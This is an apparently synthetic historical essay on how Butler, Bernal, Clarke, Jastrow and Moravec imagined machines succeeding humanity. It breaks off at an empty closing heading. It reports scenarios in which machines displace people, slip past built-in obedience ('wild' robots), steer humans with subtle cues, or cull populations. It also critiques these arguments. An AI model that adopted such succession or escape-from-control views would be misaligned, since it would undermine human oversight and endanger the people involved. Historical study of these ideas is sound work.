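# How 1990s futurists cited and reworked earlier thinkers on machine succession

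## What Butler, Bernal, Clarke and Jastrow wrote

Machine succession is the idea that intelligent machines will replace humans as the leading form of life or mind on Earth. Between 1988 and 2000 several writers popularized it, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the historian of technology George Dyson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Their main evidence was the steady growth in computing power. Some of them also cited earlier writers who they said had predicted the change: the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and the astronomer Robert Jastrow.

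Here, a forerunner is an earlier writer whom a later writer presents as one. The term describes how the later writer treats the earlier one, so Butler could be a forerunner without knowing it. A writer cites Butler by naming, quoting or listing him. Expressing a similar idea does not count as citing him, because the writer may not have read him.

Evolutionary framing means describing machines as products of variation, selection and descent, so that their rise continues the history of life. People who accept this framing tend to see thinking machines as an event in natural history, like the spread of the mammals, and are less inclined to ask who decided to build them. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray drew what may be, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the first published analogy between biological and technological evolution. Butler worked the framing out at length in 1863, though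 it is harder to say how seriously he meant it.

### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler could not in conscience become a clergyman, and his father would not let him become a painter, so in 1859 he went to New Zealand and took up sheep farming. Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared at about the same time. In December 1862 the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, published Butler's first piece on the book, a sober dialogue in which one speaker talks another through the theory. The speaker explains that living things multiply faster than their food. Cats let loose on the sheep runs eat up the quail, start on the larks, and will then face famine; the weaker cats will die, and the survivors will pass on whatever small advantages they have to their young. Darwin got hold of a copy, praised its clear and accurate account of his theory and tried to interest an English editor in reprinting it. The dialogue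 and the correspondence are both in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), which R. A. Streatfeild edited after Butler's death, and they show that Butler understood the theory before he began to use it playfully.

Six months later, on 13 June 1863, the *Press* printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter Butler signed Cellarius. He begins with his age's pride in its machines and asks where their improvement is leading. He traces every machine back to the lever, as a naturalist might trace animals back to one ancestral form, and compares the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. Because plants and animals have never changed so much in so short a time, he infers that machines form a new kingdom of nature. In his account, vegetable life grew out of the mineral world, animal life followed vegetable, and now a mechanical kingdom has appeared, of which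 the steam engines of 1863 are only primitive specimens.

In the letter, Butler writes that usefulness to human beings has played the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. People keep the machines that serve them and scrap the rest, much as a sheep farmer culls a flock, an example Butler had already used in the dialogue to explain how nature improves a species. Machines therefore change in whatever direction their owners want. This ought to make them safe, and the letter is comic because Butler argues from it to their supremacy.

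Butler observes that engineers keep adding devices that let a machine regulate itself, and he proposes that this power will be to machines what intellect has been to humanity. He then asks what sort of creature will succeed man in the supremacy of the earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". In time, he writes, we will be the inferior race and will look up to the machines as models of conduct, free of jealousy, avarice and guilt. He borrows phrases from Hamlet's soliloquy to describe what else will never trouble them, so the machines lack precisely the griefs that Hamlet counts as reasons for suicide. The passage can be read as praise of the machines' virtue or as a fairly literal description of objects that feel nothing.

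Butler then predicts that the machines will treat us well. Man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably live better as a domestic animal than he does in his present wild state. Butler argues that we are kind to our own livestock, and that our eating meat has done far more for the happiness of animals than against it. He expects the machines to be kind to us because they depend on us as we depend on the lower animals, though "They cannot kill us and eat us as we do sheep". But we depend on sheep largely by eating them, so the comparison would be alarming if it held, and it is reassuring only because machines do not eat meat.

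Butler writes that machines still need people to build, feed and repair them and to dispose of their dead. He allows that they might one day grow reproductive organs, because this would serve human interests, and says nothing would please us more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". Meanwhile, he observes, more and more people spend their lives tending machinery. He concludes that machines will eventually rule the world and that no truly philosophic mind can doubt it.

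Butler, writing as Cellarius, calls machine supremacy certain and then demands that his readers prevent it. He wants war to the death, with every machine of every kind destroyed, no exceptions made, and the race returned to its primeval condition. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he takes the objection as proof that the mischief is already done and that we have consented to our own slavery. Nothing can count against this argument, because both destroying the machines and refusing to destroy them would be taken as evidence of the danger. He ends by offering the subject free to the local Philosophical Society.

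The letter therefore contains, within a few lines of each other, a claim that machine succession will come whatever people decide and a call to action that makes sense only if that claim is false. Quoting the claim without the call to action changes the argument, and so does quoting both without the passage about sheep.

### Machines as limbs

Two years later Butler took the other side in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "a drunken night-thought"), which appeared in the *Press* on 29 July 1865, after he had gone back to England. It opens with the writer confessing that he has had a glass of hot whisky and water and may be offering a truth or a nightmare. But in a private letter, printed in his *Note-Books* alongside the text of *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler told a friend in New Zealand that he had written hardly a sentence without deliberation, and "upon tea, not upon whiskey". The letter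 does not give the article's title, but it quotes a line that appears there almost word for word.

Butler begins with the limbs of animals, which chance and competition shaped over millions of years without the animals choosing them. Then some ape learned to carry a stick. This helped the species to stand upright, the freed hand could handle more things, and the mind developed with the handling. From then on, humans could add limbs to themselves by forethought, and Butler calls the result a "vertebrate machinate mammal". The bee, he remarks, is civilised but poorly equipped with hands. It cannot attach new parts to itself, so it stays much the same from century to century, while human society keeps changing.

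From this Butler concludes that "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, was wrong to treat machines as animals and predict their triumph over mankind. He now argues that the human organism develops through its machines. An umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain, a pocket-book holds a man's memory, and a railway train is a seven-leagued foot that five hundred people may own at once. He also uses the idea for satire, since if tools are limbs, the rich have more limbs than the poor and stand higher in the scale of organisation. He likens people's respect for wealth to a dog's reverence for man, though he admits that he would hardly like to commit himself to the sentiment. He then claims "strictly scientific accuracy" for the statement that the Rothschilds are the most astonishing organisms in history.

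Butler's "Darwin among the Machines" and "Lucubratio Ebria" both start from Darwin, stress the speed of mechanical change, and treat inventions as descending with modification. They disagree about where the organism ends. "Darwin among the Machines" counts the machine as the thing that varies and descends, and so finds a rival species. "Lucubratio Ebria" counts the human being together with his tools, and so finds one species growing more complicated. No discovery about steam engines would settle this, because the disagreement is over how to count. This weakens evolutionary framing as evidence for machine succession, since the framing fits the opposite conclusion equally well, as Butler had shown by 1865.

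Butler was arguing both views at the same time, not simply changing his mind. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled rewriting and enlarging the 1863 letter for the *Reasoner*, a London paper run by G. J. Holyoake, which published it as "The Mechanical Creation" on 1 July 1865. The *Press* in New Zealand published his refutation four weeks later. Given how long mail took by sea, Butler must have finished the refutation before the enlarged letter came out in London.

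### The Book of the Machines

The two views meet in *Erewhon*, the novel Butler published anonymously in late March 1872. The narrator crosses a mountain range and finds a people who punish illness as a crime and treat embezzlement as an illness. They also have a horror of machinery. Officials confiscate his watch and show him a museum full of broken engines. He later learns that this horror comes from a treatise written centuries earlier, when Erewhon's engineers were ahead of Europe's, by a professor at the Colleges of Unreason arguing that machines would supplant mankind. The narrator translates it across three chapters as "The Book of the Machines".

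The treatise is far longer and cleverer than the 1863 letter, and much of it answers objections. The first is that machines have no consciousness. The professor replies that someone who saw the Earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have been sure that nothing conscious could ever come of it. A mollusc also has little consciousness, and machines have advanced further in a thousand years than animals have in millions. He adds that nobody can say where consciousness begins. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots straight towards the window, which he takes as a sign that it knows what it wants. Either such mechanical-looking behaviour contains some consciousness, he argues, in which case the higher machines already have the germ of it, or humans descend from things that had none, in which case conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones.

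A second objection is that machines exist only to serve. The professor agrees that they serve, but replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He says that humanity would be extinct in six weeks without its tools and its knowledge of mechanics. Machines cannot struggle for existence among themselves, he argues, but people do it for them, because any manufacturer who fails to replace old machines with better ones goes out of business. He supposes that man may end up as a kind of affectionate aphid that lives by tickling the machines.

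Butler's professor answers the objection that machines cannot breed by pointing to red clover, which cannot breed without the humble bee. The bee is part of the clover's reproductive system, and he argues that people are part of the machines' system in the same way. He compares a steam engine to a city rather than an individual, because each of its parts has its own special breeders in some workshop. He answers the objection that an engine has no will by considering its driver. The driver could stop the train whenever he liked, but he only ever wants to stop at the stations his employers have fixed, because he needs his wages for food and warmth. Without wages he stops working, as the engine stops without coal. The professor is a thorough determinist, and he regards spontaneity as a word for our ignorance.

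The concluding chapter, *The Machines*, contains the remedy. It also returns to the promise about eating. Cellarius made that promise himself in 1863, but in 1872 the professor attributes it to people he despises, who tell each other that the machines "will rule us with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us". Their case is rather persuasive. They argue that the change will take ten thousand years and be too gradual to hurt anyone's pride, that most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing more cheaply, and that it would be foolish to refuse such benefits merely because somebody else gains more. The professor does not rebut them. He says that he has nothing in common with people who reason this way, and that he shrinks with horror from the thought that his race could ever be surpassed.

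Butler's speaker says he feels the same horror at the thought that his remotest ancestors were anything other than human. If he believed that even one of them, a million years back, had been another kind of being, he would lose all self-respect. Yet his argument for machine succession has rested on descent with modification for three chapters. He has compared engines to early saurians and offered the descent of man from unconscious things as one horn of his dilemma. The contradiction is unlikely to be a slip on Butler's part, and it is about the clearest sign in the book that the reader should keep a distance from the speaker.

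Butler's professor wants to destroy every mechanical improvement of the last three hundred years, and would have preferred five hundred. The Erewhonians settle on 271 after years of wrangling over a kind of mangle popular with washerwomen, which is just recent enough to be banned. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country. The law then forbids further invention and treats inventors like people with typhus, which is a crime in Erewhon. The ban prevents machine succession there, but it also makes the people who imposed it ridiculous, and Butler does not try to reconcile the two.

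One writer tried to answer the professor. His answer repeats "Lucubratio Ebria", in places sentence for sentence, including the spade as a lengthened forearm, the seven-leagued foot, the umbrella, and the millionaires with their full complement of limbs. Butler also gives him a new worry, that machines might even out the differences between strong and weak so much that the body would degenerate, until a man was "nothing but soul and mechanism". In the story, the Erewhonians side with the professor.

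### How seriously Butler meant it

Reviewers in the spring of 1872 read the machine chapters as an attack on Darwin, meant to discredit natural selection by using it to prove that steam engines will rule the earth. This upset Butler, who wrote to Darwin to explain. In the letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872* in the Darwin Correspondence Project's edition, he describes succession as "the obviously absurd theory" that machines will supplant the human race and become a higher kind of life. He had first developed the idea "for mere fun", without any serious meaning. In the novel he used it to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. He named *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), by the Anglican bishop Joseph Butler, as his target.

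Bishop Butler had argued against people who believed in a creator but rejected the Bible. He pointed out that nature is as full of obscurities and apparent injustices as Scripture. He concluded that anyone who accepts God as the author of nature has no good reason to reject Scripture on those grounds, and that the likeness between the two makes revealed religion at least probable. The professor in *Erewhon* burlesques this method. He lists likenesses between engines and animals (feeding, pulse, rudimentary organs, kinship) until the reader grants the one likeness in dispute, that engines will keep developing as animals did.

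Butler gave Darwin several reasons for having kept quiet about the target. The book already contained as much heresy as it could bear, an explanation would have made it less plausible, and the riddle was more amusing unsolved, like the mysterious questions advertisers print for the public to puzzle over. In a second letter, *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, he says that the new preface sets the record straight about his "having intended no villainy by the machines". In that preface, dated 9 June 1872, Butler says that few things would be more distasteful to him than an attempt to laugh at Darwin. He calls the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and is surprised that no reviewer has guessed which book they aim at, but he still does not name it.

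Butler was probably telling the truth when he said he had not meant to mock Darwin. He had admired the *Origin* for a decade and had defended it in print, and their later quarrel, which may lead modern readers to suspect mockery, had not begun. But the letters are weaker evidence than they appear that he meant nothing by the machines. Butler was writing to a famous man whom he revered and feared he had insulted, so he had reason to soothe him by calling the work "mere fun". He also rewrote it twice over nine years, which people do not usually do with mere fun. A parody of Bishop Butler can explain the novel but hardly the newspaper letter of 1863, about which he claims only that the idea amused him.

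The professor conflates two claims. The first, that machines are a young form of life and will grow into a higher one, rests on analogy, and Butler explicitly told Darwin it was absurd. The second is that people now depend on machines too heavily to give them up. The professor supports this by remarking that steam has multiplied the population, that withdrawing it would be like doubling the number of mouths without adding food, and that thousands already spend their lives tending engines. These points don't depend on his analogies with potatoes and clover. Butler doesn't retract the second claim in the letters or the preface, which gives some support to readers who, like George Dyson later, find something serious under the comedy.

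In 1901, Butler wrote that his second *Press* article, the one about limbs, had led him to the theory in *Life and Habit* (1877), which treats heredity as a kind of unconscious memory, and that he believed the theory "to be quite sound". (He misremembered the second article as coming shortly after the first.) He made no such claim for the argument he published as Cellarius. Of his two accounts of machines, he therefore carried into his serious work the one in which they never succeed us because they are part of us. The statement "Butler predicted that machines would replace humanity" describes the views of two characters, a pseudonymous correspondent and a professor of unreason, whom Butler answered twice.

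### Bernal's mechanised humanity

The rival in *Erewhon* fears that human beings will be reduced to soul and mechanism. J. D. Bernal put forward a similar idea in 1929 as a hope, though this is only a resemblance. Bernal, a Marxist and a pioneer of X-ray crystallography, was still in his twenties when he published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*. The short book's title names the three enemies of the rational soul: the physical environment, the body, and the desires and confusions of the mind. Bernal asks how far science could overcome each. He opens by warning that there are two futures, "the future of desire and the future of fate", and that human reason has never learned to tell them apart.

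Bernal's argument about the flesh starts from the fact that people already extend their senses and muscles with instruments, and that surgeons can replace a lost part with an artificial one. The decisive step, he argues, will be connecting an artificial part to living nerve. After that, he sees little sense in keeping an entire body that serves mainly to feed a brain. He imagines a life in two phases, like an insect's. For sixty to a hundred and twenty years a person lives in the ordinary body, loving and playing much as people do now. Then, instead of dying, the person undergoes a difficult transformation, after which the brain lives in a short rigid cylinder, bathed in circulating fluid and wired to whatever organs of sense and movement it needs. Bernal knows that his readers will find this monstrous. He replies that normal man is an evolutionary dead end, and that mechanised man, who seems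 to break with organic evolution, really carries it further.

Bernal argues that once a brain communicates by electrical signals, it can connect to another brain as easily as to a machine. He expects linked brains to share feelings and memories as well as messages, and to form compound minds. Individuals within such a mind would still wear out, but others could replace them one at a time, so the whole would go on indefinitely with its memory intact. The compound minds would then begin to replace living brain tissue with something better made. The direct line of descent from the first life on Earth would dwindle away, and a new life would carry on its spirit but none of its substance. Finally, humanity might give up the body altogether and become a cloud of atoms in space communicating by radiation, and ultimately, perhaps, resolve itself entirely into light. Bernal cannot say whether that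 would be an end or a beginning. His account anticipates the disembodied mind of later writers, which could leave its body and continue in another material or as pure pattern.

Bernal doubts that everyone would accept mechanisation. Many people would find it repugnant and prefer their bodies, their art and their religion, and the devil of his title includes this resistance. Humanity might then split into an altered and an unaltered branch. He writes without alarm that if both had to share one planet, the altered branch might feel obliged to reduce the numbers of the unaltered. A gentler solution would be for the mechanised to leave for artificial globes in orbit while the old humanity kept the Earth, perhaps as a well-run zoo whose inhabitants never notice that they are being observed. This could be seen either as a new species abandoning mankind or as mankind, or the part of it that counted,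 moving on and leaving the stubborn behind.

The successors in Bernal's book begin as people and add machinery to their bodies; he has no intelligent machines that rival their makers. This puts him closer to "Lucubratio Ebria" than to Cellarius, though he continues the process until nothing of the original animal remains. His book describes machine succession only if the beings at the end of that process count as machines. He also presents this outcome as a possibility that people might not want and so might refuse.

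### Clarke and the tools that invented man

Arthur C. Clarke states the idea of succession most plainly in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He begins about where Butler did in 1865, with an ape that picks up a tool. Among creatures that used sticks and stones, those with defter hands, a more upright stance and a larger brain did better, so using tools led them to evolve into something new. Clarke therefore calls the old idea that man invented tools a misleading half-truth, and thinks it more accurate to say that "tools invented man". He concludes that the ape-men's tools caused them to evolve into their successor, *Homo sapiens*, but the tool we have invented, the computer, is itself our successor.

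The two halves fit together less smoothly than the phrasing suggests. In the first, tools change their users through heredity over hundreds of thousands of years, while in the second, the tool itself becomes the next creature, with no hereditary link to its user. Butler had made the same observation about the ape and the stick, and had told his readers that we are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". He took it as a reason to regard machines as human limbs, whereas Clarke takes it as a reason to expect the human part to drop out. Clarke considers a lasting partnership between man and machine, but he thinks that the organic partner will become a hindrance that has to go, and that we should have nothing to regret. He closes with Nietzsche's image of man as a rope stretched between the animal and the superhuman, and calls that a noble purpose to have served.

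Clarke's *The Mind of the Machine*, written for *Playboy* six years later (1968), barely mentions evolution and argues instead from the improvement of machines by machines. Clarke contends that the brain is itself a machine, and that even if it differs fundamentally from nonliving devices, other devices may still outdo it, as airplanes outfly birds without feathers. He considers present computers morons, but expects that once they reach real intelligence they will redesign themselves in generations lasting perhaps a few months, and that intelligent machines will quickly give way to ultraintelligent ones. He takes the term and the idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good, and quotes Good's remark that such a machine is the last invention man need make. Good had also compared building it to playing with fire, which once helped to keep the other animals at bay, and Clarke answers that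 this time we may be the other animals.

The future Clarke expects is comfortable and faintly sinister. Nearly all human labour, intellectual or not, will become unsaleable, and society will have to organise itself around full unemployment. He asks what the optimum human population would be in a world run by machines, notes that zero is one possible answer, and settles on about a million. If the machines regarded a larger number as an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an I.Q. below 150, though he hopes such drastic measures will not be necessary. The survivors will live as scattered nomads on a planet that has returned to wilderness, no longer its dominant species, while machine culture develops separately under the sea or in orbit. He compares them to the Amish in Pennsylvania, a small society living successfully inside a larger one that it does not wish to join.

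Clarke thinks the coexistence could last for many centuries. After that, our "mechanical offspring" will take up goals we cannot follow and may leave for the stars, so that we would have to run our own affairs again. He also retells a story by Fredric Brown in which engineers ask a new supercomputer whether there is a God. It first makes sure of its power supply and then answers, "Now there is." Clarke ends by suggesting that our role may be to create God rather than worship him, and that then it will be time to play. Jokes like these fill the essay and make his degree of conviction nearly as hard to judge as Butler's. His verbs help a little, since he states flatly that machines will come to think but says that science has brought man to the point where he *may* create his own successor.

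In a 1968 essay, Clarke lists his own precursors, as others later did for him. He names Talos, the bronze guardian of Crete, the talking brazen head of medieval legend, *Frankenstein*, and Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master". For the serious argument he relies on his contemporaries Good and Marvin Minsky, the MIT computer scientist. He names neither Butler nor Bernal, and nothing in the essay shows that he drew on them, though he may have read them.

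### Jastrow's silicon life

Robert Jastrow, who founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, approached the subject through the history of the brain. *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) traces the evolution of nervous systems from early animals to humans. In the closing pages, Jastrow suggests that human evolution is nearly finished but that intelligence will keep evolving, and that a new kind of intelligent life, more likely made of silicon than of flesh, will surpass humans as humans surpassed their predecessors. He also predicts that a bold scientist will transfer the contents of his mind into a computer, freeing a human mind from the weakness of the body for the first time. Later writers called this uploading.

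Finally, Jastrow reasons that many stars are far older than the Sun, and that any life around them may have gone through the same change long ago. He concludes that a mind housed in "indestructible lattices of silicon", able to live forever and travel between the stars, must be the mature form of intelligent life in the universe. His only example was Earth, where the change had not yet happened.

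## Hans Moravec: robots as humanity's descendants

Hans Moravec published most of the forecast in Jastrow's *The Enchanted Loom* two years before that book appeared. In the mid-1970s he was a graduate student at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, trying to write a program that would steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. He later directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote two popular books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998), in which he argued that robots would be humanity's descendants. The central argument of both books began as a complaint about his equipment at Stanford and already appears in essays he wrote there.

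### A million times too slow

Moravec's program needed several minutes of computing for each picture, so he often waited hours to learn whether a change had helped. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) argued that slow computers held back the whole field. He wrote that they were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match a nervous system at seeing or hearing, and that researchers kept quiet about this because they might lose their funding. He revised the essay in 1978, and his list of *Publications* dates its appearance in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* to February 1979.

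Moravec reached the figure of a million in two ways. From the number of fibres in the optic nerve and the depth of the visual cortex, he estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second on a picture of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was at least 1.6 million times too slow. He divided this by ten because a programmable computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture, which left roughly 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone. His second estimate came from counting neurons. Forty billion of them, each switching up to a thousand times a second, give 40 trillion bits a second, against about 8.5 million for the PDP-10. That ratio is closer to five million than to one million, but he wanted only a rough magnitude.

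Moravec thought computing speed was the main thing AI lacked, because intelligence seemed to have evolved easily. Vertebrates and molluscs diverged about a billion years ago, when the most complicated animals were something like the hydra, a tiny pond creature with two layers of cells and no brain. Both lines have since produced clever animals. He described a filmed octopus that worked out how to pull the cork from a sunken fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. He inferred from such cases that intelligence doesn't require improbable leaps. He compared AI to flight, which was very difficult with weak engines and fairly easy with strong ones.

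The octopus is better evidence than humans are about how likely intelligence is to evolve, since any creature asking that question must itself have evolved intelligence, however unlikely that was. But the octopus is evidence only about moderate intelligence, and Moravec himself remarks that no species except ours has developed a technological culture.

### What a human equivalent would cost

Moravec (1978) estimated the cost of the missing computing power in a companion essay, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, which was not published until 1982. A $10 million supercomputer was a hundred times as fast as a PDP-10, so matching a million PDP-10s would take 10,000 supercomputers and cost $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused". But the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s. At that rate, the price should fall to $10 million in twenty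 years, around the end of the century.

Moravec expected automated circuit design to cut the price further. He estimated that the PDP-10's components could do about a thousand times as much if engineers wired them for one task instead of general use. A thousandfold reduction would bring $10 million down to $10,000, which fits his remark that a human equivalent might soon cost a year's salary.

Moravec's estimate depends heavily on which computer he priced. In the *Analog* essay he started from small computers that cost about $1,000 each in bulk and ran somewhat slower than a PDP-10. A million of them would cost $1 billion, a hundredth of the supercomputer figure. He expected a price war to cut this a hundredfold in five years and the ordinary trend to cut it tenfold in the next five, so that $1 million would buy a human equivalent within a decade. The supercomputer calculation gives $1 billion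 after the same ten years, so his two estimates for the late 1980s differ by a factor of a thousand.

Fifteen years later, in *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted human-level robots in the 2030s, later than he had before. He again put the brain's computing power at 10,000 supercomputers, but supercomputers had become about ten times as fast, so his estimate had grown tenfold. He had also lowered his estimate of the trend, from a ten-thousandfold gain every twenty years to a thousandfold gain.

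These figures don't cover the program that would have to run on the machine, for which Moravec relied on a looser argument. About 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, and similar periods separated worms from primitive vertebrates and primitive vertebrates from humans. Technology had produced electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he expected truly smart ones by 2010. But he chose the milestones himself, and it is easy to find three events thirty years apart when you can choose which events to count.

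### Outclassed

Moravec then argued that, if his projections were right, machines merely as clever as people would still outcompete them, because the machines would cost less to make and maintain, would work without tiring and could operate in a vacuum. They could also take over their own engineering, so each generation would be smarter than the last.

Moravec applied selection to societies as well as to machines. Communities that expand fastest come to dominate, and in space a colony with more robots and fewer people expands faster, since people need air, gravity and decorated living quarters. The human part becomes "a parasitic drag". He concluded that the ratio of people to machines would approach zero and that "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes," would inherit the universe. He added that this might not be as bad as it sounds, because the machines could take the information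 in our minds and genes with them and recreate a human community if an occasion ever arose.

In the companion essay Moravec asked why any sane person would rush into this. He answered that nobody could stop alone, because if the United States gave up technological development, the Soviets would defeat it or its trading partners would outgrow it, and the ideals behind the decision would cease to matter. He added that nobody should want everyone to stop, because a civilisation that stood still would eventually meet an unstoppable virus, an asteroid or an exploding sun, and only a larger and more capable culture could cope.

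These answers support different conclusions. Competition explains why machine succession might happen even if most people disliked it, but this explanation fails if the competitors can make a binding agreement, which Moravec dismisses as an "evil and unlikely miracle". The threat of an asteroid gives people a reason to welcome succession only if they already regard the machines as themselves or their children. Someone who wants human beings to survive gains nothing from being replaced by robots that a virus cannot kill. Nearly all of Moravec's later work on this subject, including its family language, helps to support the premise that the machines are ourselves or our children.

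### The robot surgeon

For "the egomaniacs among us" who would rather not be replaced, Moravec proposed joining the machines by moving the mind itself into one. He rejected genetic engineering as merely building robots out of protein, a material that fails outside a narrow range of temperature and pressure.

Moravec describes an operation in which the patient stays awake under local anaesthetic, with an unprogrammed computer on the next table. The surgeon, itself probably a machine, examines a clump of about a hundred neurons near the surface of the brain, works out everything relevant about its structure and chemistry, and writes a program that behaves as the clump does. It runs fine wires to the edges of the clump so that the program receives the same signals as the neurons. Then it fits relays that can switch the rest of the brain from the real clump to the simulated one, and gives the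 patient a button to control them. The patient presses the button, releases it and presses it again. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and goes on to the next clump, until the whole mind is running in the computer.

Moravec called uploading "Transmigration" in 1978 and "downloading" in *Mind Children*. In his account, an uploaded person can turn up a speed control to think a thousand times faster, store copies in case of accidents, and travel to the moon as a radio signal. Two copies that have lived apart can merge their memories, and so can two different people.

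Moravec introduced the mind-transfer operation as a way to keep our humanness "at least temporarily until we think of something better", but he did not think it would preserve individuals indefinitely. He expected people to swap their own memories and skills for better ones until individuals faded into a communal mind, which would also take in dolphins, elephants and perhaps giant squid.

### Genetic takeover

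By the late 1980s Moravec had found a precedent for machine succession in the history of life. The Scottish chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first things on Earth to inherit and pass on a pattern were clay crystals, and that organic molecules developed in their service until nucleic acid could carry heredity without the clay. Cairns-Smith called such a change a genetic takeover. Moravec (1987) borrowed the phrase for the subtitle of "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway", his contribution to a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos in September 1987. *Memetic Takeover*, a later web essay by Tyler on the same theme, lists the paper beside Cairns-Smith's book *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* (1982).

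In *Mind Children*, Moravec developed the parallel. He argued that our ancestors depended almost wholly on their genes, while people now also depend on cultural information stored in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Machines do more of the work of maintaining it each year. Once they can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, "the new genetic takeover will be complete". Culture will then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA will no longer be needed. He called the result a postbiological world, in which life no longer depends on organic bodies, and expected it to differ from our world as much as ours differs from lifeless chemistry.

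The word "new" acknowledges the earlier takeover that Cairns-Smith proposed, but Moravec had reached his conclusion independently. He was already writing in the 1970s that a descendant of our culture would inherit the universe without our genes. Cairns-Smith gave him a name for the idea and a reason to think such a takeover had happened before. That reason is weaker than the phrase suggests, because the clay theory is itself a conjecture about events some four billion years ago. An important difference between the two cases is that humans, unlike crystals, could notice the takeover and object.

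Moravec partly concedes this on the closing pages of *Mind Children*. Borrowing Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker, he writes that humans have acquired partial sight and can use it "to guide the watchmaker's hand". He recommends guiding it towards still better vision. Elsewhere in the book he compares the machine takeover to an unstoppable tide, but the ending shows that he has been arguing for it as a goal.

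### Reptile, mammal, primate, person

In the 1990s Moravec gave the evolutionary framing a more practical use. He had noticed that computers did well at chess and calculus, which people find hard, and badly at seeing and picking things up, which every animal does. He argued that natural selection had perfected perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while reasoning was perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and still poorly organised. He therefore proposed that engineers build minds in the same order, and set out four generations of general-purpose robots. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec 1994) shortened the plan and raised the computing power of the last generation tenfold without changing its dates.

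| Generation | Dates | Power (millions of instructions a second) | Animal level | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Finds its way about and handles objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million | Primate | Simulates its surroundings and rehearses actions |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3 million (1993), 30 million (1994) | Human | Reasons about what it simulates |

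In a kitchen, a first-generation robot that cannot finish a step because the counter is too small will stay stuck until somebody rearranges the kitchen or changes its software. Moravec says it has the personality of a washing machine. A second-generation robot makes a few mistakes and then works out how to finish the step. A third-generation robot would have practised in simulation first. A fourth-generation robot, told that water is running in the bathtub, pictures the tub overflowing and goes to turn off the tap.

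Moravec calls this re-creation of animal abilities a "loose parallel" with evolution. "Loose" is fair, because engineers add each ability on purpose after looking at what animals do, which he likens to peeking at the answers in the back of the book. The parallel may help engineers decide the order in which to build things, but no robot in the scheme descends from another by variation and inheritance.

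Moravec's abstract for the 1993 paper also leaves the outcome open. Depending on your point of view, he writes, humanity will have produced a worthy successor or will have "transformed itself into something quite new". Butler set out that choice in two newspaper articles. Moravec covers it in one sentence, apparently because he thinks the difference matters little, but it matters a good deal to anyone who does not expect to take part in the transformation.

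### Tame and wild

Moravec expected robots to do all the work, and he proposed that governments tax the robot companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". People would live like hunter-gatherers in places with plentiful food, with short working hours and plenty of company, or like Kuwaiti citizens supported by oil revenue.

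This arrangement would depend on the companies continuing to pay. Moravec proposed that humans keep the vote to themselves and build obedience into the companies' minds with an elaborate version of the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. A corporation built this way would want to obey, and would join others in suppressing any that went wrong. He had few qualms about keeping superior minds in bondage, since engineers could design them to enjoy it. He also admitted that the companies would study their customers closely enough to steer them with small cues, as adults redirect toddlers, which makes it less clear who would be in charge.

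In Moravec's account, people could become machines if they gave up their legal standing as human beings, their pensions and their right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive complete freedom in space and enough money to start a homestead there. Moravec called them Exes, and used the same name for company divisions in space whose parent firms had failed. Exes would redesign themselves at will, trade inventions and sometimes eat one another, and he wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter". He thought that humans who waited too long on Earth before joining them might routinely be eaten as well.

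In *Robot*, Moravec calls obedient machines "tame" and those beyond our constraints "wild". His synopsis of the book suggests that tame superintelligences could protect and support us "for a while", but that the future belongs to the wild ones, which will spread into space and turn matter into thought. An illustration in the first chapter shows why he thinks people should be glad to retire. It pairs an African village with Manhattan and a stone axe with a microchip, with a caption saying that culture has changed much too fast for our biology to keep up.

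In the same synopsis, Moravec says he considers intelligent machines inevitable in the near term, barring cataclysms, and grants that they could rather quickly displace us from existence. He is less alarmed than many because he regards them as our progeny, built in our image, "ourselves in more potent form". His most quoted advice is that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

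Moravec supports the inevitability claim by observing that each improvement in robots will profit whoever makes it. This is a reasonable basis for expecting capable robots, but not for expecting anyone to release the wild kind, which by his own account his laws, taxes and police clauses are meant to restrain. Humanity's comfortable retirement depends on these restraints working, yet they must eventually fail or stop mattering for succession to be complete.

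### Whom Moravec cites

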